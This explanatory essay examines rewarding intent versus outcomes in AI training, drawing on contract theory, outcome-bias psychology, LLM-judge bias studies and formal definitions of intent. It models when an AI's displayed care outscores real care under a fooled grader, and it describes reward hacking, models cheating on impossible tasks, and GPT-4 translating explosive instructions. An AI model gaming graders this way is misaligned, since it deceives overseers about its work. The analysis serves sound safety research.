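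Workers can read a contract and look for loopholes before they start, but a policy-gradient update strengthens only behavior the model has already tried, so a loophole may go unused for a long time. The late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues studied suggests that this protection can weaken as training continues.

### When the measure covers only part of the job

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills on the test. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance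 rating.

Holmström and Milgrom showed that the critics can be right even if the measure is accurate. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor attends to detail, and the job is worthless without attention to detail. Time spent on either is equally burdensome to the contractor. Any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to put all effort into finishing on time, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price. This is true even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

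In less extreme cases, the best rate of pay for the measured task, with a risk-neutral worker, is

*B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively, and *k* is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. If *B*₁ is 1, *B*₂ is 2 and *k* is 0.4, the best rate is 0.2, a fifth of what the measured work is worth. If *k* is 0.5, the best rate is zero. If more effort on the measured task leads the worker to put more into the unmeasured one as well, *k* is negative and the employer should pay more than *B*₁.

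This result does not depend on risk aversion, so it applies to training better than the 1979 result does. For the disk-space agent, freeing space is the measured task, and keeping the records safe may be the unmeasured one. A strong reward for free space would draw effort away from checking backups. This is a reason to measure care as well, provided that the measure captures it.

A fixed wage has no direct counterpart in AI training, because a model learns nothing from a score that never varies. The nearest equivalent is to do no reinforcement learning on the task. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people are willing to work up to a point without a bonus, so their contractor still does decent work for a fixed price. A developer would have to rely on whatever care the model learned in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Skipping reinforcement learning can be the better choice, as Redwood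 Research found when all of its training tasks had faulty tests.

Employers can also restrict what a worker may do, which Holmström and Milgrom treat as a substitute for incentives when performance is hard to assess. A developer can remove the agent's authority to delete folders without judging its motives. Their model also favours giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. One agent could be scored on finding space, while a separate agent with no stake in that score approved deletions. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described his work as moving from narrow models of pay for performance towards this broader view, in which firms make extensive use of non-financial instruments.

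### A model of gaming

Holmström's 1979 principle assumes that the signal depends on effort in a known way. If a worker can produce the signal without the effort, doing so is in effect a second task. Holmström and Milgrom mention this possibility in a footnote, noting that an employer should weigh the resources wasted on manipulation against the real work the incentive produces.

A small model shows when manipulation pays. Let the training score be

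*R* = (1 − *w*) × outcome score + *w* × intent score

The model being trained has a limited amount of effort, such as the number of tokens it can write. It can put each unit into real care, such as restoring a file from the backup, or into display, such as writing a paragraph about how seriously it takes data loss. A unit of care adds 0.3 to the intent score and 0.08 to the outcome score, the gap between the 2% and 10% harm rates. A unit of display adds nothing to the outcome score but 0.5 to the intent score, because the grader finds a fluent paragraph more convincing than a terse command.

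Care then earns 0.08(1 − *w*) + 0.3*w* per unit, and display earns 0.5*w*. Display pays better once *w* exceeds 0.08/(0.08 + 0.5 − 0.3), or about 0.29. In general, if care adds *o* to the outcome score and *c* to the intent score, and display adds *d* to the intent score, the threshold is

*w*\* = *o* / (*o* + *d* − *c*)

When *d* is no larger than *c*, display does not pay better at any weight.

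| Change from the first case | *o* | *c* | *d* | Display pays better above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.5 | *w* = 0.29 |
| Grader more easily impressed | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.8 | *w* = 0.14 |
| Grader compares claims with commands | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.35 | *w* = 0.62 |
| More training tasks with faulty backups | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.5 | *w* = 0.60 |
| Harm rates of 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.0009 | 0.3 | 0.5 | *w* = 0.004 |

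The last row is a problem for supporters of rewarding intent. A developer most wants another signal when accidents are rare. But care then adds almost nothing to the outcome score, so even a tiny weight on intent makes displaying care a better choice for the system than taking it. The developer then has to make the grader harder to fool or build training tasks in which carelessness causes harm more often.

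A low *w* also conflicts with the purpose of the credit, since even with a perfect grader a sincere failure outscores a lucky success only if *w* is above 0.5. In the first case of the table, however, display starts to outscore care at a *w* well below 0.5. The point at which this happens is above 0.5 only when *o* is greater than *d* − *c*, meaning that care improves the outcome by more than display's advantage with the grader.

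Audits can remove that advantage. Suppose a closer inspection exposes 30% of displays and turns their credit of 0.5 into a penalty of 0.5. A unit of display then earns an average of 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2 on the intent score, which is less than care earns, so display no longer has an advantage over care at any weight. The calculation assumes that the model cannot tell which attempts the auditor will inspect. Byrnes's argument about undetected breaches depends on the same condition.

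The model may overstate the harm from display by assuming that it uses up effort needed for care. A sentence about data loss takes few tokens, so an agent might write it and still check the backup. If display does not reduce the effort available for care, credit for intent can strengthen care. At *w* = 0.5, a unit of care earns 0.19, compared with 0.08 under a pure outcome reward. This benefit disappears once display alone brings the intent score to its maximum. If the maximum is 1, two units of display are enough to reach it. Care can then no longer raise the intent score, and the reward for a unit of care falls to 0.04, half of what it would be under a pure outcome reward.

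The figures are invented, so they cannot show how often gaming happens, though researchers have observed models gaming their graders in training experiments. They identify what a developer would need to measure, which is how much credit a model can gain by looking careful compared with being careful.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), offer a stricter way to judge a reward. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies (ways of behaving) in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that should clean three rooms, each worth 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the true values are 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is safe because it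 never reverses the order of two policies, though it may fail to distinguish them.

By this standard, keeping *w* below 0.29 does not make the combined score safe. At *w* = 0.2, one unit of care adds 0.124 to the score and one unit of display adds 0.1, so care scores higher when effort is equal. But an agent that puts in two units of display scores 0.2, which is more than an agent that puts in one unit of care, even though the second agent produces the better true outcome. Pure outcome scores can fail the same test when they omit something that matters, as the robot's attic reward does.

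Very few proxy rewards are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a model can follow any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant. They describe their definition as conservative. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite order, regardless of whether training would find that reversal or how much harm it would do, so a hackable reward may still be good enough in practice.

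### Rewarding an act instead of a motive

A developer can avoid judging motives by rewarding an observable act that a sincere agent would choose anyway. The best-developed example is rewarding a model for admitting ignorance. Most tests of language models give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can only help. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring is one reason models state falsehoods confidently. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could score "I don't know" below a reasonable-looking answer that contained falsehoods.

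They propose adding a confidence threshold, *t*, to the instructions for each question and scoring as follows:

- a right answer earns 1
- "I don't know" earns 0
- a wrong answer earns −*t*/(1 − *t*)

A model that has probability *p* of being right earns an average of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) by answering, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. A model with an 80% chance of being right then earns an average of 0.2 by answering, while one with a 60% chance loses an average of 0.6 and should abstain. Older versions of the American SAT and several Indian entrance examinations used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated openly because the right level of caution depends on it. They also want it included in the main benchmarks, which developers work hardest to improve.

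The grader does not have to judge whether the model is honest. A model that aims for the truth and one that aims only for a high score will both abstain when their chance of being right is below the threshold, provided that they estimate that chance accurately. The rule can therefore make behaviour more reliable, but it gives no evidence of what a model will do when nobody is scoring it.

The disk-space agent could have a similar rule, with a score of 0 for leaving the folder alone and reporting that it could not verify the backup. At *t* = 0.95, losing the records would score −19. At the harm rates given earlier, careful deletion would score an average of 0.6 and careless deletion an average of −1, so an agent that could not check the backup would do best to report the problem. The rule therefore favours care on average, but a careful agent that lost the records through bad luck would still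 receive the full penalty of 19, with no credit for having sincerely tried.

Getting the incentive right does not guarantee that training will work. Arora and colleagues used a reward of the form 1 for success, *t* for taking a fallback and 0 for an error, and their model learned to take the fallback every time. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives exactly the penalty rule above. In a simple policy-gradient method, the baseline cancels the subtraction and the division only changes the step size, so the penalty rule has no obvious protection against the same collapse.

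Telling a model the scoring rule does not ensure that it answers only when it is likely enough to be right. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later journal version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions, stating the scoring rule in each prompt. The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had refused every question. These were finished models given the rule only in the prompt, so the test does not show how well they would do after training on it.

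The same experiment gave some support to the claim that scoring shapes which methods developers adopt. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, this method reduced errors but lowered the score, so a developer would have had reason to reject it. With the rule stated in the prompt, the method improved the score for every model at every penalty.

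The rule requires someone to choose *t*. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on the harm a mistake would do, which varies by question and by user, but their scheme treats all wrong answers alike. It also needs a grader that can recognise a wrong answer, so it helps little when an agent's mistake goes unnoticed for months.

### Appeals, audits and judges

Some would go further and treat reward hacking as a problem of institutional design. On this view, "hacking" is a misleading word, because the developer's rules do reward what the model did. No developer can list every unwanted method in advance, and a more capable model will search the gaps more thoroughly, so patching them one at a time won't keep up. Courts face a similar difficulty, since they have no direct access to the truth and any participant may be mistaken or dishonest. They cope by using appeals, rules of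 evidence and judges who decide independently of one another.

The first proposal is a right of appeal. If a task is impossible because a file is missing, cheating may be the only way to score. A model could instead stop and submit evidence that the file is missing, which a separate judge could easily check. To discourage false appeals, the model would also report the probability that the judge will uphold its appeal. Its penalty would be the squared difference between that probability and the verdict, which counts as 1 if the appeal is upheld and 0 if it is rejected. As with the abstention rule, the model does best by reporting its actual estimate. If the true chance is 30%, reporting 30% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while reporting 90% gives 0.57.

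A model could still avoid the penalty by never appealing. The developer would therefore have to ask the model for a probability at random moments and include some tasks known to be impossible. After each task, the model could also report any cheating and receive a separate reward for an accurate report. That reward must not reinforce the actions during the task, or the model may learn to cheat in small ways so that it has something to confess. When the model's report contradicts the grader's finding, a more thorough judge would investigate. Occasional random audits would cover the cases in which neither the grader nor the model reported a problem, because a successful deception would produce the same result.

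In the gaming model, these measures reduce the reward for display. They also give the AI system a legitimate way to respond to an impossible task, which changing *w* cannot do. Much of the scheme is untested, and each added judge brings its own errors. A grader that keeps searching for faults may start to fail honest work, and judges trained on similar data may share a blind spot. The appeals rule makes the AI system's stated probability match the final judge's verdict, so if that judge is consistently wrong, the system will learn to predict the error.

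## Experiments on how people weigh intent against outcome

People tend to rate a decision higher if it turned out well than if it turned out badly, even when the person deciding could not have known which would happen. Psychologists call this error outcome bias. It matters for training because developers build automated graders from ratings, many of which come from people. If those people know what happened to the customer records when they rate how careful the AI was, a grader trained on their ratings will partly measure luck.

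### Outcome bias

A bad result is sometimes fair evidence of a bad decision, because the judge may not know what the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) removed this reason for judging by results by giving participants all the relevant information the decision-maker had, including the probability of each result. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when told that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when told that the man died.

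Across all matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher after a success. The true effect may be larger, since each student saw both versions of a case and many remembered and repeated their first answer. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had rated successes higher.

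Gambles left even less room for hidden knowledge or skill. In one, a man could take a guaranteed $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated the choice to take the $200 higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

The bias also affected whom people trusted. In the last experiment, each student saw only one result and said whether another student should choose between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card won $20. In one version, the other student drew from a deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to a deck that was half red. Switching makes sense after a losing card but much less after a winning one. But of the 29 students who saw wins, 13 became more willing to let that person choose and one became less willing. Of the 29 who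 saw losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-operation case in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, with 692 online participants who each saw a single version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations. Both gaps are larger than in the original study, but the change of design makes the sizes hard to compare. This one case may also produce an unusually strong effect.

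Only 44 participants said that results should not count, and they showed the bias too. Most of the others thought that results should count. In every group the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". A developer therefore can't assume that raters will try to ignore the result, because many of them don't think using it is a mistake.

### Wrongness and blame

How much the outcome counts also depends on what the rater is asked to judge. Fiery Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, gives the example of two drunk drivers in Massachusetts. The one who hits a tree can expect a $250 fine, while the one who hits a child faces between two and a half and 15 years in prison. Their behavior seems equally wrong, but giving them the same punishment seems unfair.

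Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, had volunteers read short stories on a website. The stories varied in whether a person believed an act would cause harm, whether the person wanted the harm, and whether the harm happened. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding, and the partner either burns a hand or happens to let go in time. Separate groups answered four different questions, and Cushman calculated how much of the variation in their ratings each factor explained.

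| Question | Belief | Desire | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the person deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

A rater who decides how heavily to penalise an agent is answering something close to the last question. Asking raters whether the deletion was wrong, then converting their answers into scores, might reduce the influence of luck, though it may not fall as low as 3%. Intentions in the stories ranged from malice to complete innocence, and differences that large leave little variation for outcomes to explain. Among agents that nearly all mean well, outcomes could explain much more of the variation.

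Cushman's stories also stated each person's beliefs and desires, whereas a grader has to infer them, and harm affects the inference. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) describes research by Kneer and Machery that separated two reasons people punish severe harm more harshly. People inferred more carelessness when the harm was severe, and they still punished severe harm more after the researchers controlled for that inference. The tendency to infer carelessness from severe harm would distort a rating of care however a developer worded the question.

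In a further experiment, Jenny's partner let go in time but then picked up another piece of hot metal and was burned anyway. In stories like this, participants put less blame on the person who had tried to cause harm than they did when nobody was harmed. Cushman explains this with two mental processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, while in the other they start from the act and consider the person's state of mind. When people find a different cause for the harm, the first process leads them to clear the person who meant harm. People might likewise put less blame on a careless agent if a disk failure had destroyed the records before the agent could delete them.

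### The trembling-hand game

Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, measured what people did with money instead of asking them about punishment in stories. The first player divided $10 by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. The selfish die had four faces that gave the first player everything, one that split the money evenly and one that gave it all to the second player. Of the other two dice, one favoured the even split and the other favoured giving the second player everything. The choice of die therefore showed the first player's intention, but any die could produce any of the three divisions.

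The second player could then add or subtract up to $9 from the first player's money at no personal cost, and had to commit in advance to a response for each of the nine combinations of die and result. Among 30 second players, 11 responded only to the result, 14 responded to both result and die, and five gave the full $9 whatever happened. Nobody responded to intention alone. On average, a stingy result lowered the response by $4.29 compared with an even split, while choosing the selfish die lowered it by $1.47 compared with the fair one.

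Some of this was a dislike of unequal shares. When a single unbiased die left the first player no choice, a stingy result still lowered the response by $2.17. But the effect was about twice as large when the first player had partial control. Confusion about the dice is an unlikely explanation, because 28 of the 30 second players mentioned a die's most likely result when explaining which die they expected the first player to choose.

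The second players gave very little extra reward for choosing the generous die instead of the fair one, and the difference was not significant. They treated intention mostly as grounds for punishment. Raters like these would more readily withhold credit for a bad aim than give extra credit for a good one. Neutral raters might behave differently, since the second players had lost money themselves.

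### Why people may punish accidents

Cushman and his co-authors suggested two reasons why such a habit might be useful. First, people who will meet again can gain by teaching each other a lesson, provided that the person who caused the accident has some control over whether another happens. Second, results are harder to fake than intentions. Anyone who causes harm can claim to have meant well, and a rule that excuses accidents rewards that claim even when it is false. Punishing accidents removes this reward and gives people a reason to take more care.

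Both reasons are conjectures. The game was anonymous, lasted one round and offered no chance to deceive, so the researchers had to suppose that players brought habits from elsewhere. Baron and Hershey similarly conceded that the bias they studied could be useful. They thought judging by results was most useful when the judge knows little else and the decision-maker has a motive to deceive.

*Why we forgive what can't be controlled* (Martin and Cushman, 2016) reports a case in which the habit of judging people by outcomes goes wrong. A doctor can choose between a treatment with a 66% chance of full recovery and one with a 33% chance, and will get a prestigious publication if the patient does not recover. The doctor chooses the better treatment, and it fails. In another version, an allergy rules out the worse treatment, so the doctor has no choice. Participants punished people who freely did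 the right thing more than people forced into it, even though they rated the character of those who chose freely as better. They saw those who chose freely as having caused more of the harm, though not as having intended it.

If the purpose is to teach, this punishment teaches the wrong lesson, because the doctor had already picked the better option. Supporters of rewarding intent want to avoid punishing this kind of sincere failure.

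In *To Punish or to Leave*, players could either punish a partner who rolled dice or decide whether to play with that partner again. The paper predicted that punishment would depend on both result and intention, while the choice of partner would depend on intention alone, since intentions are a better guide to future behaviour than accidents. Developers make both kinds of decision when they correct a model during training and when they choose which model to release. Evidence of intent may be more useful for the second decision, because it can inform the developer without becoming part of the training score, which the model could learn to game.

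These experiments show that people punish accidents, but they do not establish that the punishment makes anyone more careful. Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a project designed to test this directly, using dice and darts to see whether people learn better when they are punished for the result or for the intention. In Harvard University's *What really matters* (2009), Cushman suggested that people and policymakers ask whether it "might be fairer to focus on intent."

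### Moral luck

The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made this question of fairness famous under the name "moral luck". MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 15*, a set of course notes, states the principle behind the objection, which is that we cannot morally assess people for what is due to factors beyond their control. On this principle, two people who differ only in luck deserve the same judgement. The puzzle is that people find the principle convincing but still judge by results.

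One possible explanation is that people react to harm because it is usually evidence of a bad aim or carelessness. If so, someone with better evidence should rely on that instead. For training, this supports ignoring the outcome only if the better evidence is nearly complete. In the earlier example with a fairly accurate grader, harm still counted somewhat against the disk-space agent even when the grader judged that the agent had been careful.

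Many philosophers think it is unfair to let luck in results affect how we judge people, but accept the influence of luck in circumstances or character. Hartman, in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*, argues that this position is unstable. The same difficulty applies to the model, which controlled neither the false backup log nor the training that gave it its aims. If lack of control excuses the model for the lost records, it would seem to excuse a bad aim as well.

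A developer does not need to settle that dispute, because a training score is meant to change behaviour, and a low score can be useful even if the model does not deserve it. The objection still matters in practice, because a rater who mistakes luck for carelessness gives scores that are wrong on average.

### What carries over to training

The argument for punishing accidents applies to AI models in some respects. Like the people for whom judging by results may be worthwhile, a model partly controls its results, attempts the same kind of task many times, and can give a false account of its reasons.

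An AI system in training learns from a penalty differently than a person does. The title of a paper by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, states the distinction. An employee who checked the log but still lost the records would probably take a reprimand to mean that they should test the backup next time. A policy-gradient update doesn't communicate that lesson, and it makes every action in the attempt less likely, including checking the log. A rater who gives a harsh score as a warning to be careful may therefore discourage the system from taking precautions.

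Outcome bias also causes a problem when a developer adds a score for intent to a score for the result. The earlier calculation of what the two scores show together assumed that the grader's errors were unrelated to the outcome. That assumption fails when the grader knows about the harm, because the harm then lowers the intent score as well as the result score.

In the replication, the ratings of the physician's decision differed by 0.23 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which roughly indicates the size of the effect. If raters marked down the care shown in a sincere failure by that much, the failure would earn 0.77*w* instead of *w*. The weight on intent would then have to exceed 0.56, instead of 0.5, for a sincere failure to outscore a lucky success, and higher still if raters also gave lucky successes some credit for care.

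Developers can measure the bias by hiding the result from some raters. They could show three groups the same session, in which the agent deletes the folder. The first group's version would stop there, the second's would add a note that the backup restored correctly, and the third's a note that it was empty. Comparing the first group's ratings with the third's would show how much bad luck lowers them, and comparing the first with the second would show how much good luck raises them. Neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues included a version without a result, so their figures cannot separate the two effects.

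If the bias is large, raters can score care without seeing the result, and the developer can add the outcome score separately. This is harder in a long session, because the agent's later messages may reveal that the records are gone. Hiding results also withholds information about what counts as adequate care. For example, the crashed backup shows that logs can be wrong, which raters ought to know. The developer can tell them this and have them apply the stricter standard to every later session, whether or not the records survived.

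### Language models as judges

A model used as a grader could have the same bias, because it learned from human writing and often from human ratings. The closest recent research is on a related error. *BiasScope* (2026) defines "fallacy-oversight bias" as a judge's tendency to check only whether the final conclusion is correct and miss logical errors in the reasoning. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) includes this error among the biases it tests for in seven language-model judges. A judge with this bias would approve of an agent that succeeded by luck, such as the one that reasoned "backups are usually fine". To test for the opposite mistake, marking down a sound decision because it ended badly, researchers would need to give a judge the same decision with different results, as in Baron and Hershey's cases.

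A judge's explanation may not reveal what influenced its verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and Rohban (2025) attached irrelevant labels to pairs of responses and had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare them. Both models favoured responses labelled as new over those labelled as old, and responses attributed to an expert over those attributed to an ordinary person or a language model. Neither model properly acknowledged the labels' influence, much like the students who believed they had ignored the results.

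Telling a model judge to disregard information it has been given may not help either. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), eight models scored 20 fixed texts with and without information about an earlier score. Seven of them gave clearly lower scores when they had the information. Neither an explicit warning nor a request to reason step by step reduced the effect, though both were tested on only one combination of model and task. An earlier score is a more direct hint than a lost folder, so the comparison is loose, but it favours withholding the result from a model judge over instructing the judge to ignore it.

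## Attempts to define and measure intent in AI systems

To score intent, a grader needs a definition it can check a model against. Everyday definitions refer to what an agent wants and believes, which nobody can simply look up in a model's weights. Several researchers have instead defined intent by what an agent would have done if the facts had been different.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would remove the agent's reason for acting as it does. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and would stop if they were certain to grow without water. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him regardless, so he intends to get the money. He would still light the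 fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

The formal version compares two averages:

average utility of the actual behaviour ≤ average utility of an alternative, with the outcome guaranteed

Utility measures how good a result is for the agent. Suppose free space has a utility of 10 for the disk-space agent, the effort of deleting the folder subtracts 1, and the agent is indifferent to the records. Deleting the folder then gives it 9. If the space were going to become free anyway, doing nothing would give it 10, so it would not delete the folder. This means it intended to free the space. If the records were going to be lost anyway, doing nothing would give it 0, so it would still delete the folder. This means it did not intend to lose the records. A saboteur that values only the loss of the records would intend to lose them but not to free the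 space.

The definition needs two refinements. First, an agent may have several reasons to act, none of them sufficient alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her tax, but would not give for just one of these benefits. The definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed anyway, would leave the agent no reason to act. Donating also signs Alice up for the charity's newsletter, but that outcome is not in the set. Second, the definition must exclude luck. If a spy's false signal never reaches a submarine, and the submarine enters the minefield on its own, the spy did not intentionally cause this, even if the spy wanted it to happen.

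Nobody knows a language model's utilities, so the researchers added a version of the definition that uses only behaviour. A tester changes the situation so that the outcome is guaranteed and checks whether the agent acts differently. The researchers proved that the two versions agree if the agent acts optimally whatever the tester changes and departs from its baseline behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

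The researchers tried this on GPT-4. A user wrote that they thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 advised taking the aspirin, with a caution about allergies. Its advice changed once help was certain, which the researchers take as evidence that it had intended to get the user medical help.

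The same test can reveal an aim that is not apparent from an agent's training score. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. Other researchers trained an agent on such levels, then put a coin directly in front of it. The agent ignored the coin and ran on to the end. By the definition, it did not intend to get the coin, although it had been rewarded for getting the coin in training. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course for them.

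A developer could also distinguish between agents that behave the same way by removing one possible reason for the behavior and seeing whether it continues. Suppose one agent managing disk space opens the backup log to confirm that the backup is complete, and another opens it only so that the session shows a check. If the developer gives both agents proof that the backup is complete, only the second still has a reason to open the log. If the developer instead tells them that the session will show a check whether or not they make one, only the first does.

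The test works only if the added sentence changes nothing else. In another exchange, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, but it cannot distinguish between two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the substance. Or it may have recognised them, and the explicit mention made it put more weight on avoiding harm, in which case the teaching may have been intentional.

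### Testing many models

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the test into a benchmark. The researchers had GPT-4 write 669 multiple-choice questions about being helpful or harmless, each with two good responses, a neutral one and two bad ones. In one question, a user is struggling to save money. If the model suggests making a budget, the researchers repeat the question with a note that the user already has one. The model passes if it then chooses the other good response or the neutral one.

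GPT-4 passed 92% of the helpfulness questions and Claude 3 Opus passed 85%. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 16%, the score expected from random choice (a two-in-five chance, twice). With two worked examples in the prompt, it passed 71%. The examples probably showed it how to use the added note rather than giving it a wish to help people, since the researchers found that smaller models struggled to adapt to new information. A low score on this benchmark can therefore reflect poor comprehension instead of a bad aim.

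A second set of 915 scenarios tested whether models intended to use unethical means. In one, a user wants a better job. The researchers counted a model as intending the unethical means if it gave ordinary advice at first, but suggested spreading rumours about the user's superior once it learned that the superior's job was the only suitable one. GPT-4 switched in this way in 27% of scenarios, Claude 3 Opus in 29% and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 38%. The researchers noted that random choice would give 25%, and concluded that no model consistently intended unethical means.

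Random choice is a lenient standard, because a model that always declined the unethical option would score zero. GPT-4 began with the ordinary advice in 82% of scenarios, so it abandoned that advice for the unethical option in about a third of them. The options were meant to be only slightly unethical, and the model had to pick one of two. The researchers acknowledge that the test is circular, since GPT-4 wrote the questions on which they tested it. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly useful for showing how the test works.

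### Foreseen side effects

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues built on the two-stage definition in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). An agent intends to affect something, such as whether a patient survives, if another action would be at least as good were the result already fixed. It intends a particular result if it thinks that result is possible and no other possible result would be better for it. A surgeon whose patient dies in a risky cancer operation therefore intended to affect the patient's survival but did not intend the death.

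Ward, MacDermott and colleagues object to the second stage. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and earns more the longer people watch. Its best possible result is that a viewer falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot make this happen. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends viewing only when the viewer is asleep, and not when its addictive recommendations keep the viewer watching. Ward and colleagues instead tie intent to results that the agent's choice affects.

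A tester also has to decide which alternatives to compare with the action, because the choice affects which intentions the test finds. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man can save George, save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or do nothing. If he saves George, comparing that choice with doing nothing shows only that he intended to save George, while comparing it with saving Tom and Jim shows that he also intended to protect his shoes. Likewise, a grader who compares an unapproved deletion with doing nothing will find that the agent wanted to free up space. Comparing the deletion with asking for permission may also show that the agent wanted to avoid the delay.

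Both definitions exclude harm that an agent foresees but does not want, though such harm can count as intended in law. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) gives the example of a plane owner who plants a bomb on the plane for the insurance money, knowing that everyone on board will die. Under the 2018 definition, the owner did not intend the deaths, because the owner would have planted the bomb even if the passengers could somehow survive. In England and Wales, a jury may still find intent, which lawyers call oblique intent, if the deaths were virtually certain and the owner knew it.

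Ashton's version of oblique intent also covers plans that will probably fail. If a bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the deaths it would cause are unlikely, but they are certain if the plan succeeds, so he counts them as obliquely intended.

| What the disk-space agent wanted and believed | Causal definitions | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted the records destroyed | Loss intended | Loss intended |
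| Wanted free space and knew the records would be lost | Loss unintended | Loss obliquely intended |
| Wanted free space and thought a loss unlikely | Loss unintended | Loss unintended, but perhaps reckless or negligent |

A developer who used either causal definition unmodified would credit an agent for its intent even if it knowingly destroyed a customer's records to make room. Few supporters of rewarding intent would want that. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) points out that the legal rule is also easier to apply in one respect, because a judge of oblique intent need not identify the agent's ultimate aim. A grader would only have to establish that the agent had some aim and knew what would follow. If the agent had read in a log that no backup existed, that would be strong evidence that it knew.

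The American Model Penal Code, which many states have adopted at least in part, distinguishes purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A developer could score an agent on the same scale instead of asking only whether it meant well.

Whether an outcome counts as a means or a side effect can depend on how the tester describes the case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless it hits a man on a side track. The person who diverts the trolley intended the man's death if the tester treats the collision and the death as one event, but only the collision if the tester treats them as separate events. The disk-space case has the same ambiguity. The agent deletes the folder to free space, so it intended to lose the records if the tester treats the deletion and the loss as one event.

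In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) apply the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's account of intent to agents that learn by trial and error without an internal model of the world. On Duff's account, an agent intends a result if it wants the result, believes its action might produce it, and acts because of that belief. They argue that a reward can stand in for the want, and the agent's training experience can stand in for the belief, though they allow that this may stretch the word "belief". They conclude that anyone judging such an agent's intent must also look at the environment in which it trained.

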